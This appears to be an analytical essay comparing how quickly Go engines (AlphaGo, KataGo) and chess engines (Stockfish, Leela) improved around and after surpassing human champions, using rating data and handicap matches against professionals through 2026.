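| AlphaGo Zero | 89–11 against Master | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 4 TPUs |

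*TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.*

AlphaGo gained 2,041 points in these two years, or about 1,020 a year. The two strongest versions each ran on a single machine, so bigger machines don't explain the rise. Zero's neural network, choosing moves without search, was rated 3,055, only 89 points below the complete AlphaGo Fan.

The first version of AlphaGo was already much stronger than earlier programs. A chart from Google DeepMind (2017) places Crazy Stone, one of the strongest of those programs, at about 1,900, some 1,200 points below AlphaGo Fan. At the rates estimated for 2006 to 2015, that gap would have taken seven to nine years to close. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues) reports that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs, which implies a similar lead of nearly 1,100 points. The paper adds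 that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away.

*Truth from Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human. The best human's rating would then be below 3,685, which is slightly lower than AlphaGo Lee's. On that basis, AlphaGo gained the 595 points between its Fan and Lee versions while catching up to the best human. It gained the 1,446 points from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero after surpassing the best human, at about 910 points a year.

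Go engines probably surpassed the best humans in 2016, since Master had already won its 60 online games in January 2017. AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie in May 2017 is better understood as the point when the evidence became convincing. Using that match as the crossing date would make Master's gain seem like part of the catch-up to humans.

Games against people confirm only part of this lead. A player who wins 60 games out of 60 is probably at least 500 points stronger than the opposition, but a lead of 1,200 points would fit the same score. The rest of the estimate comes from games between programs, and these tend to exaggerate differences when the programs are closely related. For this reason, Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation. Even if the true gain after AlphaGo Lee were only half the measured one, it would exceed 450 points a year,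 well over twice the rate before AlphaGo.

### Leela Zero, ELF and KataGo

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so later engines could not play against it, but other programmers rebuilt its method from the published papers. Volunteers lent their computers to Leela Zero, an open-source project. Facebook's AI researchers built ELF OpenGo using thousands of graphics processors. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, wrote KataGo, which became the strongest open engine.

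KataGo started well behind the leading programs. Its first serious run lasted a week in February 2019, and *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the result as "a likely strong pro or perhaps just-super-human level". A 19-day run that ended in June 2019 slightly surpassed ELF's final network, using about a fiftieth of the computation. The third run, from December 2019 to June 2020, produced much stronger networks. KataGo's project page rates networks from the second and third runs on one scale, using tens of thousands of test games. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so these ratings can't be compared with AlphaGo's.

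| Network | Date | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 20 blocks | June 2019 | 908 |
| Leela Zero, late 40-block network | – | very roughly 1,250–1,450 |
| KataGo, 20 blocks | June 2020 | 1645 |
| KataGo, 40 blocks | June 2020 | 1919 |

*A block is a group of layers in the neural network.*

The best network gained 1,011 points in a year, almost exactly AlphaGo's pace. Part of this gain comes from the test, in which every network examines the same number of positions per move, regardless of time. A 40-block network takes about twice as long per position as a 20-block one of similar width. The project estimates that doubling an engine's speed adds 150 to 250 points, so the gain at equal thinking time was probably 760 to 860. Comparing the two 20-block networks avoids most of this problem, and they are 737 points apart.

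These figures overstate how fast the best engines were improving, because KataGo spent part of the year catching up with Leela Zero. AlphaGo Zero's place on the scale is unknown. KataGo's author thought in 2020 that KataGo was probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero, but no games exist to test this.

### How far the pace fell after AlphaGo

Server ratings are another way to estimate progress, but comparing top ratings from different years would be misleading. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, connected a new version that won nearly every game against his version from three years earlier, yet it received a lower rating (Coulom, 2021, in *CGOS rating has drifted a lot*). He then reconnected a version with the same neural network and hardware as the old one. It was rated 3618, compared with 4065 for the original (Yamashita, 2021, in *CGOS source on github*). The scale had apparently drifted by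 about 450 points, perhaps because older programs that linked the weak engines to the strong ones had left the server.

Ratings from a single date avoid this drift. In January 2021, the top version of KataGo was rated 4762 on CGOS and ELF's second version 3686, a gap of 1,076 points. Excluding games lost on time widens the gap between ELF and the leader to 1,240 points, and also excluding games between related programs narrows it to 1,103.

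ELF was a replication of one of AlphaZero's training runs. If it was about as strong as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's best engine of October 2017, the leading engines gained roughly 330 to 380 points a year from then to January 2021. That is about a third of AlphaGo's rate and about twice the rate before AlphaGo. The estimate is probably too high, because ELF was limited to 800 simulations a move on the server, while the top KataGo entry apparently ran on four graphics processors, judging by its name. ELF may also have been weaker than AlphaGo Zero, in which case some of the gain only brought the leading engines back to AlphaGo Zero's level.

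KataGo has continued to improve since November 2020 through a public training run on volunteers' computers. There is no good yearly rate of improvement for this period. In the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, one user quotes a rating of about 13,227 for a leading network. That rating is based only on games between KataGo's own networks, so it can't be used to measure how far KataGo is above AlphaGo Zero's 5,185. According to the project page, the ratings may also be mildly inflated.

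KataGo has kept improving, according to updates listed on a 2026 version of its training site. A network design introduced in January 2023 was about as strong as the previous 60-block networks but ran faster. A larger version in May 2024 was by far the strongest network yet for a given number of positions. In March 2026 an outside researcher released a strong network trained with a new procedure, mostly on the project's existing games. In April the project switched to a still larger network for generating games. Later in 2026 it added support for transformers, the network design behind large language models, which its release notes describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation.

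### Money or the game

DeepMind's departure sharply reduced the computing devoted to Go. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million training games in 40 days, or about 5 million a week. Volunteers for KataGo's public run had contributed 95 million games by spring 2026, an average of roughly 340,000 a week. In one week that spring, 30 contributors supplied 133,000 games. The weekly number was almost the same, 132,000, on an older version of the KataGo site, when the run's total was 60 million. These counts give only a rough comparison, because the games differ in the computing they require and in how useful they are for training.

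Rating gains also slow over time when new games are added at a constant rate. A post in the *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* thread recommends plotting KataGo's rating against the logarithm of the amount of training data when extrapolating it. In the third run, for example, the 40-block network gained 207 points between days 47 and 96, as the run roughly doubled in length. If each doubling adds about the same amount, the next 207 points would take about 96 more days and the following 207 about 192. Better training methods can offset this slowdown, as they did in the later runs.

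Alternatively, engines may be running out of room to improve because they already play close to perfectly. The small 9×9 board may be an example. Yamashita's graph shows a big jump on the full board in 2016, when deep learning arrived on the server, and he remarks that improving at 9×9 seems very hard. When KataGo topped the 9×9 ratings in May 2020, it won close to half of its games against the strongest opponents, lost one and drew the rest. So many draws suggest that the best engines rarely make a losing mistake on that board.

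On the full board, by contrast, doubling an engine's speed still adds an estimated 150 to 250 points, so the slower version must be making mistakes that a longer search would correct. This estimate comes from KataGo playing itself, and the gain against other opponents could be smaller. Engines also have specific weaknesses. In Yamashita's 2021 thread, KataGo's author described a late Leela Zero network that lost a game by misjudging a ladder, a capturing sequence that human players learn early. He also described a complicated corner opening in which several strong engines fell into traps because it had rarely come up in their games against themselves.

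KataGo had similar trouble with a famous problem from a 1713 Japanese collection. The June 2019 version was superhuman but still had large gaps in its play, and it missed many of the problem's key ideas. A modest amount of computing filled this gap. Jane Street reports that after another week of training, mostly on positions from the problem, KataGo handled it well and found apparent improvements on the best human solution.

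*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) compares the engine directly with perfect play, but only on endgame puzzles that a solver can work out exactly. Nobody can do this for a whole game. The evidence so far suggests that progress on the full board slowed mainly because of limited money rather than because engines were nearing perfect play, though rating points may exaggerate how much room for improvement remains. In 2026 Shin Jinseo beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, which seems hard to reconcile with a rating lead of well over a thousand points for KataGo.

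### Go beside chess

Chess engines improved at a fairly even pace before and after they surpassed human champions, gaining roughly 50 points a year on the Swedish rating list until 2020. Go engines gained between 136 and 183 points a year before AlphaGo, about 1,000 a year in the two years around when they surpassed human champions, and perhaps 350 a year in the next three.

Rating gains in Go and chess aren't directly comparable, because draws narrow the rating gaps between strong chess engines and full-board Go normally has no draws. White's compensation for moving second in Go is usually a fractional number of points, such as 6.5 or 7.5, so the final scores can't be equal. The pattern of gains within each game is more informative. Go engines improved fastest around the time they surpassed human champions and just after. Chess engines also made their largest one-year jump soon after surpassing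 human champions, in 2008, though faster hardware accounted for a good part of it.

The timing of the rapid gains in Go probably had more to do with the arrival of neural networks and a wealthy developer than with anything special about human level. The best programs were still around amateur 5 dan when both arrived. AlphaGo then reached the level of the best humans in two steps, and the same team kept improving on it for another year and a half with much the same method.

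## What rating points mean near the top

Comparing points gained per year assumes that 100 points represent the same amount of progress at every level. A 100-point lead does predict a score of 64% anywhere on the Elo scale, but that score can come from very different mixes of wins, draws and losses. If a 1,900-rated player draws a fifth of its games against an 1,800-rated player, a 64% score means 54 wins, 20 draws and 26 losses in 100 games. AlphaZero also scored 64% in its 2017 match against Stockfish, but with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, according to *Truth from Zero*.

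Draws are more common near the top of chess, so a rating lead of a given size tends to mean a higher ratio of wins to losses there than lower down. Go normally has no draws, so its ratings mostly don't have this problem.

### How draws shrink a rating gap

The Elo formula counts a draw as half a win for each side, so frequent draws pull both scores towards 50%. The 2020 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online tournament, is a good example. Stockfish beat Leela with 18 wins, 9 losses and 73 draws, a score of 54.5 out of 100. Its lead by the usual formula, and its lead if the draws are left out, are

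400 × log₁₀(54.5 / 45.5) = 31 points

400 × log₁₀(18 / 9) = 120 points

Neither figure is precise. If the two engines were equal, Stockfish would still win 18 or more of 27 decisive games about one time in 16. But the second figure is nearly four times the first entirely because of how the formula treats draws. For small leads, leaving out the draws multiplies the rating gap by roughly 1/(1 − D), where D is the share of games drawn.

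The next table keeps the ratio at two wins per loss and changes only the share of draws. The last column shows the lead if the stronger engine won every decisive game.

| Share of draws | Lead with two wins per loss | Lead with no losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 120 | no limit |
| 20% | 95 | 382 |
| 50% | 58 | 191 |
| 73% | 31 | 96 |
| 90% | 12 | 35 |

According to Stockfish's developers, the draw rate between top engines of similar strength approaches 100% when they start from balanced positions, especially in slower games on powerful hardware. So a new version can be clearly better than the old one but gain only a few rating points.

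Stockfish 19 looks like such a case. It gained up to 44 points and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. Without draws, three wins for every loss would imply a lead of 191 points.

The gain and the pair record come from separate tests, but the forum thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (Jouni and Damas Clásicas, 2025) reports all the counts from a similar test. A development version of Stockfish played 4,902 games against Stockfish 17, winning 1,605, losing 1,012 and drawing 2,285. Counted in pairs of games, it won 773, lost 183 and tied 1,495.

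| How the same games are scored | Result | Rating lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By game, draws count half | 2,747.5 of 4,902 | 42 |
| By game, draws left out | 1,605 to 1,012 | 80 |
| By pair, ties count half | 1,520.5 of 2,451 | 85 |
| By pair, ties left out | 773 to 183 | 250 |

The new version won more than four times as many pairs of games as it lost, but most pairs were ties, and it won nearly all its winning pairs by only 1½–½, half a point better than an even split. Over the whole test, these half points raised its score from 50% to 56%, which is worth 42 rating points.

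### Unbalanced openings, game pairs and faster games

One of the three main ways engine testers get more decisive results is to start games from unbalanced openings, in which White already has an advantage close to the border between a draw and a win. A stronger engine can then win with White and still draw with Black.

Testers who use unbalanced openings need to score games in pairs, with colours reversed for the second game, because if White wins both, the pair shows little about which engine is better. Most of Leela's nine wins in the 2020 final came from openings that Stockfish also won with colours reversed. Testers can also give the engines less time to think, which leads to more losing mistakes.

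These choices can more than double the measured rate of progress. The table below combines tests from Stockfish's *Useful data* page, Pohl's *VLTC Stockfish testing* (2026), and NCM, a site that plays each development version against Stockfish 15.

| Stockfish versions | Openings | Time per engine | Gain | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 to 17 | balanced | 60 seconds | 72 | 23 |
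| 14 to 17 | balanced | 10 seconds | 108 | 34 |
| 14 to 17 | unbalanced | 60 seconds | 164 | 52 |
| 14 to 17 | unbalanced | 10 seconds | 165 | 52 |
| 15 to September 2025 | unbalanced | 30 seconds | 106 | 31 |
| 15 to September 2025, scored by pair | unbalanced | 30 seconds | 232 | 69 |
| 16 to 19 | unbalanced | 30 minutes | 94 | 30 |

*Engines also get a little extra time for each move.*

In the first row, Stockfish 17 won 13,475 game pairs against Stockfish 14 and lost 131, a ratio of about 100 to 1, but its rating lead was only 72 points.

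Scoring games in pairs also spreads out a whole rating list. In *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist*, Pohl (2026) rated 16 entries from 120,000 games with unbalanced openings. The gap between first and last was 209 points when he scored each game separately and 519 when he scored the same games in pairs.

Very fast games also widen rating gaps. In games of about five seconds per engine, Stockfish's developers measured gains of 468 to 564 points from version 8 to version 15, depending on the openings. When version 16 played version 8 at tournament pace for the Swedish list, its score implied a lead of 147 points.

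Unbalanced openings also limit how large a rating lead can get. In Pohl's 30-minute games, White won 9,847 of 27,000 and Black won 39. If Black almost never wins, the best an engine can normally do in a pair of games is win with White and draw with Black. That is a score of 75%, or a lead of 191 points. Stockfish 17's lead of about 165 points over Stockfish 14 is close to this limit, which may be why the longer games didn't reduce it.

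Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the engine Komodo, prefers to rate engines by wins and losses alone. In *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* (2021), he suggests approximating this by using openings near the border between a win and a draw and doubling the usual rating gain. This works well for the test against Stockfish 17, where doubling the 42-point gain gives 84 and leaving out draws gives 80. But leaving out draws also has a drawback, because the rating gap grows without limit as the weaker engine's wins approach zero.

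Stockfish's developers also measure how much extra thinking time an older version needs to play level with a newer one. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 in 10-second games and about 16 times as long in 60-second games. By this measure, Stockfish 17's advantage grew in the slower games, although its rating lead from balanced openings fell from 108 points to 72.

### The rating of perfect play

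Draws might also limit how high chess ratings can go. Nearly everyone who studies the game believes that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, a strong enough engine could sometimes draw with a perfect player, and those draws would cap the perfect player's rating.

Regan expresses the argument through the Elo formula. Suppose an engine can draw a share d of its games against any possible opponent. It scores at least d/2, so no opponent can lead it by more than

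400 × log₁₀((1 − d/2) / (d/2)) points

The limit is 191 points if the engine can draw half its games, and 798 if it can draw only one in 50.

In notes for his University at Buffalo seminar, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan considers it plausible that Stockfish 17 could score at least 25% against any opponent, on ordinary hardware with two hours a game plus 30 seconds a move. That would put the highest possible rating in the 3800s, and he treats 3500 to 4000 as the reasonable range for perfect play. The engine would have to vary its moves a little, or an opponent who knew the program could steer it into positions it plays badly.

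The 25% assumption seems reasonable, although nobody can test an engine against every possible opponent. Stockfish 14 scored about 40% against a version three years newer in 60-second games from balanced openings. Later progress hasn't contradicted the limit, since Stockfish 19 is only 59 points above Stockfish 17 in Pohl's 30-minute games.

Two other estimates of a perfect player's rating are now below Stockfish's, which is about 3650 on one CCRL list. An early formula of Regan's gave 3571, and a separate argument gave just under 3600 by assuming that a 2800-rated human could draw one game in 50 against a perfect player. Stockfish's rating doesn't strictly refute either estimate, because the CCRL list and human ratings have different zero points.

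At the other extreme, extending the rise in draw rates in a straight line until every game is a draw gives a rating of about 5,200. But the best engines already draw nearly every game against each other from balanced openings, at ratings far below that. Extending the gain from each extra move of search gives nearly 6,900, assuming those gains don't diminish.

Even "perfect" players could have different ratings. One that picked randomly among the moves that don't lose would never make a theoretical mistake, but it might give away so many advantages that Stockfish could draw almost every game. One that also chose moves that were hard to answer would win more often and have a much higher rating.

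In Go, a perfect player could in principle win every game, so frequent draws don't create a rating ceiling as they do in chess. Regan expects Go's ceiling to be higher, partly because each player makes over 100 moves and a small difference can decide the result.

### Judging moves instead of results

Regan's intrinsic ratings avoid the problem of draws because they depend on a player's moves. Regan and Haworth's *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* describes a model that estimates a player's sensitivity to small differences between moves and consistency in avoiding bad ones. Regan sets these two values so that the model predicts both the player's average error and how often the player chose the analysing engine's top-ranked move.

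In Regan's early formula,

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error per move, in pawns

so a player whose moves lose an average of 0.057 pawns is rated about 2,700, and each further 100 points requires a reduction of 0.0065 pawns. At 1,800 that is about 6% of the player's remaining error. At 3,400 it would be 58%, and at 3,500 the player wouldn't have that much error left to remove. If this straight line held all the way up, 100 points would become steadily harder to gain by the proportion of mistakes a player has to eliminate.

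The linear relationship between rating and error seems to hold fairly well for people. *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023) reports that Regan and Haworth had found a good linear fit from 1,600 to 2,700 by 2019, but that the fit became visibly curved when they had enough games to cover 1,000 to 2,800. The statistician Jeff Sonas attributed the curve mostly to rating policies that had distorted the scale below 2,000. The International Chess Federation corrected its ratings in March 2024, and Regan found a straight line again in the data for January 2025, though he cautions that this rests on a single month. So a 100-point gain may well represent the same reduction in error at 1,800 as at 2,700.

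The evidence does not extend to the strength of the best engines. Regan estimates that the engine analysis behind these data plays at only about 3100 to 3200 strength, and that results above 3100 are mostly noise. A linear fit to average error in games from July to December 2024 put perfect play at 3193, which is too low. A fit to how often players match the engine's first choice put it above 5000. But strong engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time in his tests, so a player could be perfect without matching one engine every time.

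These limits also weaken Regan's finding that engine progress "flattens out over time". His method rates Chess 4.7 at 2120 in 1978, Deep Blue at 2850 in 1997 and Jonny, the 2015 computer world champion, at 2970. Ratings therefore rose by 38 points a year up to Deep Blue and by 7 a year afterwards. However, the 1978 rating has an error margin of 490 points, and Jonny's is near the level where the method stops distinguishing engines. The computer world champion was also not always the strongest engine available. Junior won the title in 2013, but four other engines led the CCRL list that March.

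### Ratings from games between relatives

Games between closely related programs can exaggerate progress. Successive networks from one training run play similarly and share many weaknesses, so a new network may beat the previous one by exploiting a mistake that unrelated opponents don't make. If it scores 60% against the previous network, it gains 70 rating points, even if it would gain only 50 against other engines. Over 100 such steps, this would overstate the total gain by 2,000 points.

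KataGo's training rating of about 13,227 is especially vulnerable to this. AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 is more trustworthy because matches against human professionals partly anchor its scale, though Zero's own rating comes only from games against other programs.

On the Go server CGOS, removing games between related programs reduced KataGo's January 2021 rating lead over ELF OpenGo by 11%. This is a rough measure of how much such games can widen rating gaps. The effect may be larger in training ratings, because programs on CGOS meet a wider range of opponents.

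Stockfish's recent gains show little sign of inflation. Its developers reported gains over version 17 of up to 20 points for version 17.1 and up to 46 for version 18, which suggests that version 18 was about 26 points stronger than 17.1. In Pohl's tournament, a development version from three weeks before version 18's release was rated 22 points above 17.1, and nearly all its games were against other engines. However, those engines may share some of Stockfish's weaknesses, and the test conditions differed.

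Earlier forecasts based on self-play were less accurate. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson had his program Belle play itself at different search depths and found a gain of about 200 points for each extra move it looked ahead. A follow-up found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven. In 1990 the team behind Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, projected that a search of 14 or 15 moves with deeper extensions would reach a rating of 3400. A rival team led by Hans Berliner warned that such projections had repeatedly been too high, and argued that deeper search alone would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Deep Blue beat the champion, but Regan's analysis rates its moves at 2850. Much of the error in the 3400 forecast may have come from extending a trend too far rather than from using related opponents.

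### Effects on the comparison

Draws make chess engines' progress after they surpassed humans look slower than it was. If a fifth of games were draws in the early years and three quarters are now, counting only decisive games would multiply small early rating gains by about 1.25 and small recent ones by about 4. These draw rates are only illustrative, but a small correction would be enough to remove the slowdown. On the Swedish list, the top rating rose 58 points a year until 2006 and 48 points a year from 2006 to 2020, so the later gains would need to be only about a fifth larger to match the earlier ones.

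Draws are less likely to explain the whole slowdown after 2020. Comparing ratings from the final Swedish list gives a gain of 13 points a year. Switching from balanced to unbalanced openings multiplied Stockfish 17's lead in 60-second games by 2.3. Multiplying the yearly gain by the same factor would give about 30 points, still about half the rate before 2006.

Unbalanced openings and pair scoring make recent progress look faster by comparison if only the recent results use them. A rate of 69 points a year from game pairs is higher than the old Swedish figures, but the older engines' gains would also be larger under the same scoring. A ceiling, if one exists, would make later gains in chess look smaller by any measure based on results, because even large improvements in play would earn few points near it.

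In Go, rating engines by their games against related engines makes progress after they surpassed humans look faster. An 11% reduction, like the one on the Computer Go Server (CGOS), would lower AlphaGo's gain after the Lee Sedol match from about 910 points a year to about 810. That is still more than four times the highest estimate of the yearly gain before AlphaGo.

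## Handicap games against human professionals

Games without a handicap stop being a useful test once one side nearly always wins. Under the Elo formula, a human rated 700 points below an engine should score 1.7 points in 100 games, and one rated 800 points below should score 1.0. Telling them apart would take many hundreds of games. If the engine starts without a knight in chess, or the human starts with extra stones on the board in Go, the score can return to near 50%, and a few dozen games become informative. The size of the handicap needed to even the score shows how far the engine is ahead of people.

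The evidence is limited because most matches have ten games or fewer and time limits vary a lot. Still, the head start that engines can give strong humans has grown quickly in chess since 2024, but there is little sign that it has grown in Go since 2019. Both results depend heavily on how programmers tuned the engine and how long the human had to think.

### Chess, from a pawn to a knight

In August 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, played four games against Stockfish with 45 minutes a side plus a little extra per move. In two games he could consult an old version of the engine Rybka, and in the other two Stockfish started a pawn short. Stockfish won 3–1. In January 2016 Nakamura lost 2½–1½ to Komodo, with a different small head start in each game, such as a pawn or a few free moves. So a pawn was probably not quite enough for a top grandmaster. But a knight was still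 far too large a handicap for the engine in 2020, when the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1.

That began to change when programmers adapted Leela for handicap games. The first big test was a ten-game match in March 2024 against David Navara, a Czech grandmaster rated 2688, which Sadler (2024) describes in *GM David Navara*. Leela ran on four high-end graphics cards and started each game without a knight. Navara had played through more than 250 of its earlier games and settled on a few simple rules, such as exchanging queens and keeping the position quiet. He won 7–3. He found the first two games, at five minutes plus three seconds a move, so easy that he shortened the time limit to give Leela a better chance. Both his losses came at the faster speeds.

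In January 2025 the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight knight-odds games against Leela at the slow pace of classical tournaments. He won the first two but took the match only 4½–3½. According to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), where Larry Kaufman reported the results, Leela's operators raised its search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions a move after three games. Leela won the remaining five games 3–2, though Kaufman thought the improvement could be a coincidence. Even with the higher limit, Leela used only about a second and a half per move.

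The next day Fabiano Caruana, the world number two, tried the same handicap at three minutes plus two seconds a move and lost 8½–½.

| Date | Human side | Leela starts without | Time per player | Score (human–Leela) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | 5 min + 3 s, later 3 min + 2 s and 3 min + 1 s | 7–3 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | classical | 4½–3½ |
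| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3 min + 2 s | ½–8½ |
| February–December 2025 | grandmasters from the world top 50 | rook | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 14½–44½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players, mostly of master strength or just below | rook | 90 min + 30 s | 9–22 |
| Early 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen, for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 20–14 |

*The extra seconds are added for each move.*

Navara's score implies that he was 147 rating points stronger than Leela playing without a knight, while Caruana's implies that he was 492 points weaker. If the two grandmasters were equally strong, Leela gained about 640 points in ten months at the same handicap. The real gain was surely smaller, because Navara prepared for weeks' worth of games and had more time in some of them, whereas Caruana seems to have played a casual session. Even half that gain would equal more than six years of progress on the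 Swedish rating list.

### Playing well from a lost position

This improvement differs from an improvement in general strength. An ordinary engine looks for the best move against an opponent as good as itself. When it starts a knight down, nearly every move loses against such an opponent, so it has little basis for choosing a move that makes the win hard for a human over one that makes it easy.

Kaufman explained the difference in December 2024, in a forum thread about a rapid match between Leela and the American grandmaster Awonder Liang (Brunetti and Kaufman, 2024, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*). He discussed a lost position in which Black could either give up a rook or make a king move that allowed a forced checkmate. An ordinary engine might give up the rook because that delays the loss, but Kaufman likened this to resigning. He would make the king move, because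 the checkmate required a sacrifice that even a grandmaster could miss if nobody told him it was there. Both moves lose against perfect play, but he argued that a 1% chance of saving the game is better than 0.001%. He considers Leela's odds bots very good at finding such practical chances.

Against Navara, Leela relied on a setting called contempt, which makes it avoid simple positions even if that means giving up another pawn or two. The later bots also had networks trained for particular handicaps. The network for knight, bishop and rook odds dates from late 2024, and a year later nobody had trained a better one. Kaufman credits the progress since then to changes in the search, and he expects the odds bots to keep improving much faster than engines do at standard chess.

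His claim is plausible because engine programmers have worked on ordinary chess since the 1950s but had spent only about two years on this project. The odds bots were still early in their development, and they had plenty of human opponents. By December 2025, Lichess, the free chess server where they play, had recorded more than a million of their games. So the fast gains from 2024 to 2025 look more like catching up with humans a second time, now at odds chess, than like further progress beyond human level, even though the underlying engine had been superhuman for years.

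### Rook odds and the value of thinking time

A tournament in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 gives the best evidence from games with a slow time limit. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that nineteen players met at a chess club and mostly used real boards, with prize money for wins and draws. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games running at once on one graphics card.

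Playing without a rook, Leela won 18 of 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, which gave Leela a performance rating of 2321. Against players with master titles, the figure was 2417. Kaufman says this is because the bot is set up for an opponent strong enough to score evenly against it, so it repeats moves for a draw when the opening has gone badly. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on. The performance ratings may also be a little low, because 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their ratings.

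Humans had to play surprisingly accurately to win with an extra rook. By Lichess's measure, which compares each move with Stockfish's choice, no human won with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90% to 92%.

Kaufman uses these and earlier games to estimate each handicap's value, counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1, and how strong a human must be to score 50% at that handicap in classical chess.

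| Missing piece | Value in pawns | Rating for an even match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knight | 3.0 | about 2600 |
| Bishop | 3.5 | – |
| Rook | 4.0 or slightly more | about 2400 |
| Queen | 8.0 | – |

Going from rook to knight odds therefore reduces Leela's handicap by one pawn and is worth about 200 rating points. If each of the other three pawns were worth the same, Leela with all its pieces would play at about 3200 on the human scale, several hundred points below the ratings of top engines on their own lists. This estimate is crude, because a pawn is probably worth more to stronger players, who waste less of the advantage, and because Leela was moving at blitz speed with a network trained for losing positions. But it suggests that the human and engine scales are still only loosely linked.

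A knight is a much larger handicap than the pawn Nakamura received in 2014. By Kaufman's values, the handicap at which a strong grandmaster is level with the engine at classical speed has risen to about three pawns. Players of Nakamura's class could still expect to win at knight odds given enough time. Their break-even handicap in 2014 is unknown, but it was probably more than one pawn.

Leela does much worse at rook odds when its human opponents have more time. Its performance rating was 2909 in blitz against the top-50 grandmasters and 2321 at the classical pace in Jerusalem, a difference of nearly 600 points. The usual estimate is that people play about 500 points better at classical speed than at blitz, so a handicap seems to make thinking time more valuable. A player with an extra rook mainly has to avoid overlooking anything, which is easier with an hour and a half to think.

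The 2026 challenges used larger handicaps, but only in blitz. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the first, in which Leela gave up its queen for the opponent's knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a winning score over 30 games. At three minutes a game, Leela scored over 86% against strong players, so he allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Xiong, whose official blitz rating is over 2700, eventually won 20–14 after a losing first day. In the next challenge, from 21 March, Leela played without both knights. Kaufman expected that only a player of Xiong's class would win this one too, but by his account one international master had already won test games convincingly with the extra second.

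### Two stones in Go

Until AlphaGo, professionals gave Go engines a head start. The first well-known match in which the human received handicap stones came in December 2019, when Lee Sedol, who had just retired, played HanDol, an engine from the South Korean company NHN. Lee won the first game with two stones, lost the second with none, and lost the third with two. HanDol reportedly still received the usual 7½ points of compensation for White, which would have made Lee's head start considerably smaller than a normal two-stone handicap.

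In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world number one, played three games in Seoul against KataGo with a two-stone handicap and half a point of compensation. With two stones, Black makes two moves before White makes one. Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the head start at about 17 points of territory. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) puts it at 18½, with a 99% chance of winning for Black by the engine's estimate. That estimate assumes Black plays on like an engine, so it is a poor guide to a human's chances.

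Shin had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, had to move within 20 seconds, and couldn't calculate while Shin was thinking.

Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed on Frank Lantz's blog that August, thinks an odd early move by KataGo unsettled Shin, who suspected a trick, played too cautiously, and then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre.

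In the second game Shin steered into the "flying knife", a long and notoriously difficult corner sequence that fills much of the board. He had memorised the correct responses from studying KataGo, so he kept his lead through about a quarter of the game. He survived a sharp fight in the middle of the game, briefly thought he was losing, and won by 4½ points after nearly five hours. In the third game he avoided fights altogether and won by 11½ points, losing only seven points of his starting advantage.

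Morse rejects as absurd the idea that Shin could have kept an even game close, and he is probably right. Seven points is about what White normally gets for moving second, which would suggest a close game, but Shin gave up points on purpose to make the position simpler, which a player can only do with a big lead.

The 2–1 result surprised people because professionals usually do badly at this handicap. FineArt, an engine from the Chinese company Tencent, regularly gives them two stones online and, by Morse's estimate, wins about 90% of the games. If Shin had only a 10% chance of winning each game against KataGo, he would have won at least two of the three games about one time in 36, or one time in ten with a 20% chance. Luck can't be ruled out, but Shin also had much better conditions than professionals have in the FineArt games, which allow a minute a move and which nobody takes very seriously.

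KataGo also has a setting for handicap games, which the organisers apparently left off or turned down. It draws on training games in which one copy of KataGo searched far more positions than the other, so the stronger copy learned to play aggressive moves that a weaker opponent can't refute. Contempt has roughly the same effect in Leela. KataGo's strange third move in the first game makes Morse suspect that something like this setting was active, though by his account it should have been off. The sponsors plan to repeat the match every year. Next time they may turn the setting on and let KataGo think during its opponent's turns, while keeping the two-stone handicap.

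According to the forum thread *Code Name* (2026), anonymous professionals played seven games against an engine called GreenSpot at a less formal event in April 2026, with only five minutes each followed by 30-second periods. They lost on time with three stones, won with four, won one of three games with five, and won both with six. Nobody knows how good these players were, or whether GreenSpot's makers had trained it to provoke mistakes. But the break-even handicap was closer to four or five stones than to two, which hints that the conditions matter a lot and fits the large effect of thinking time in chess.

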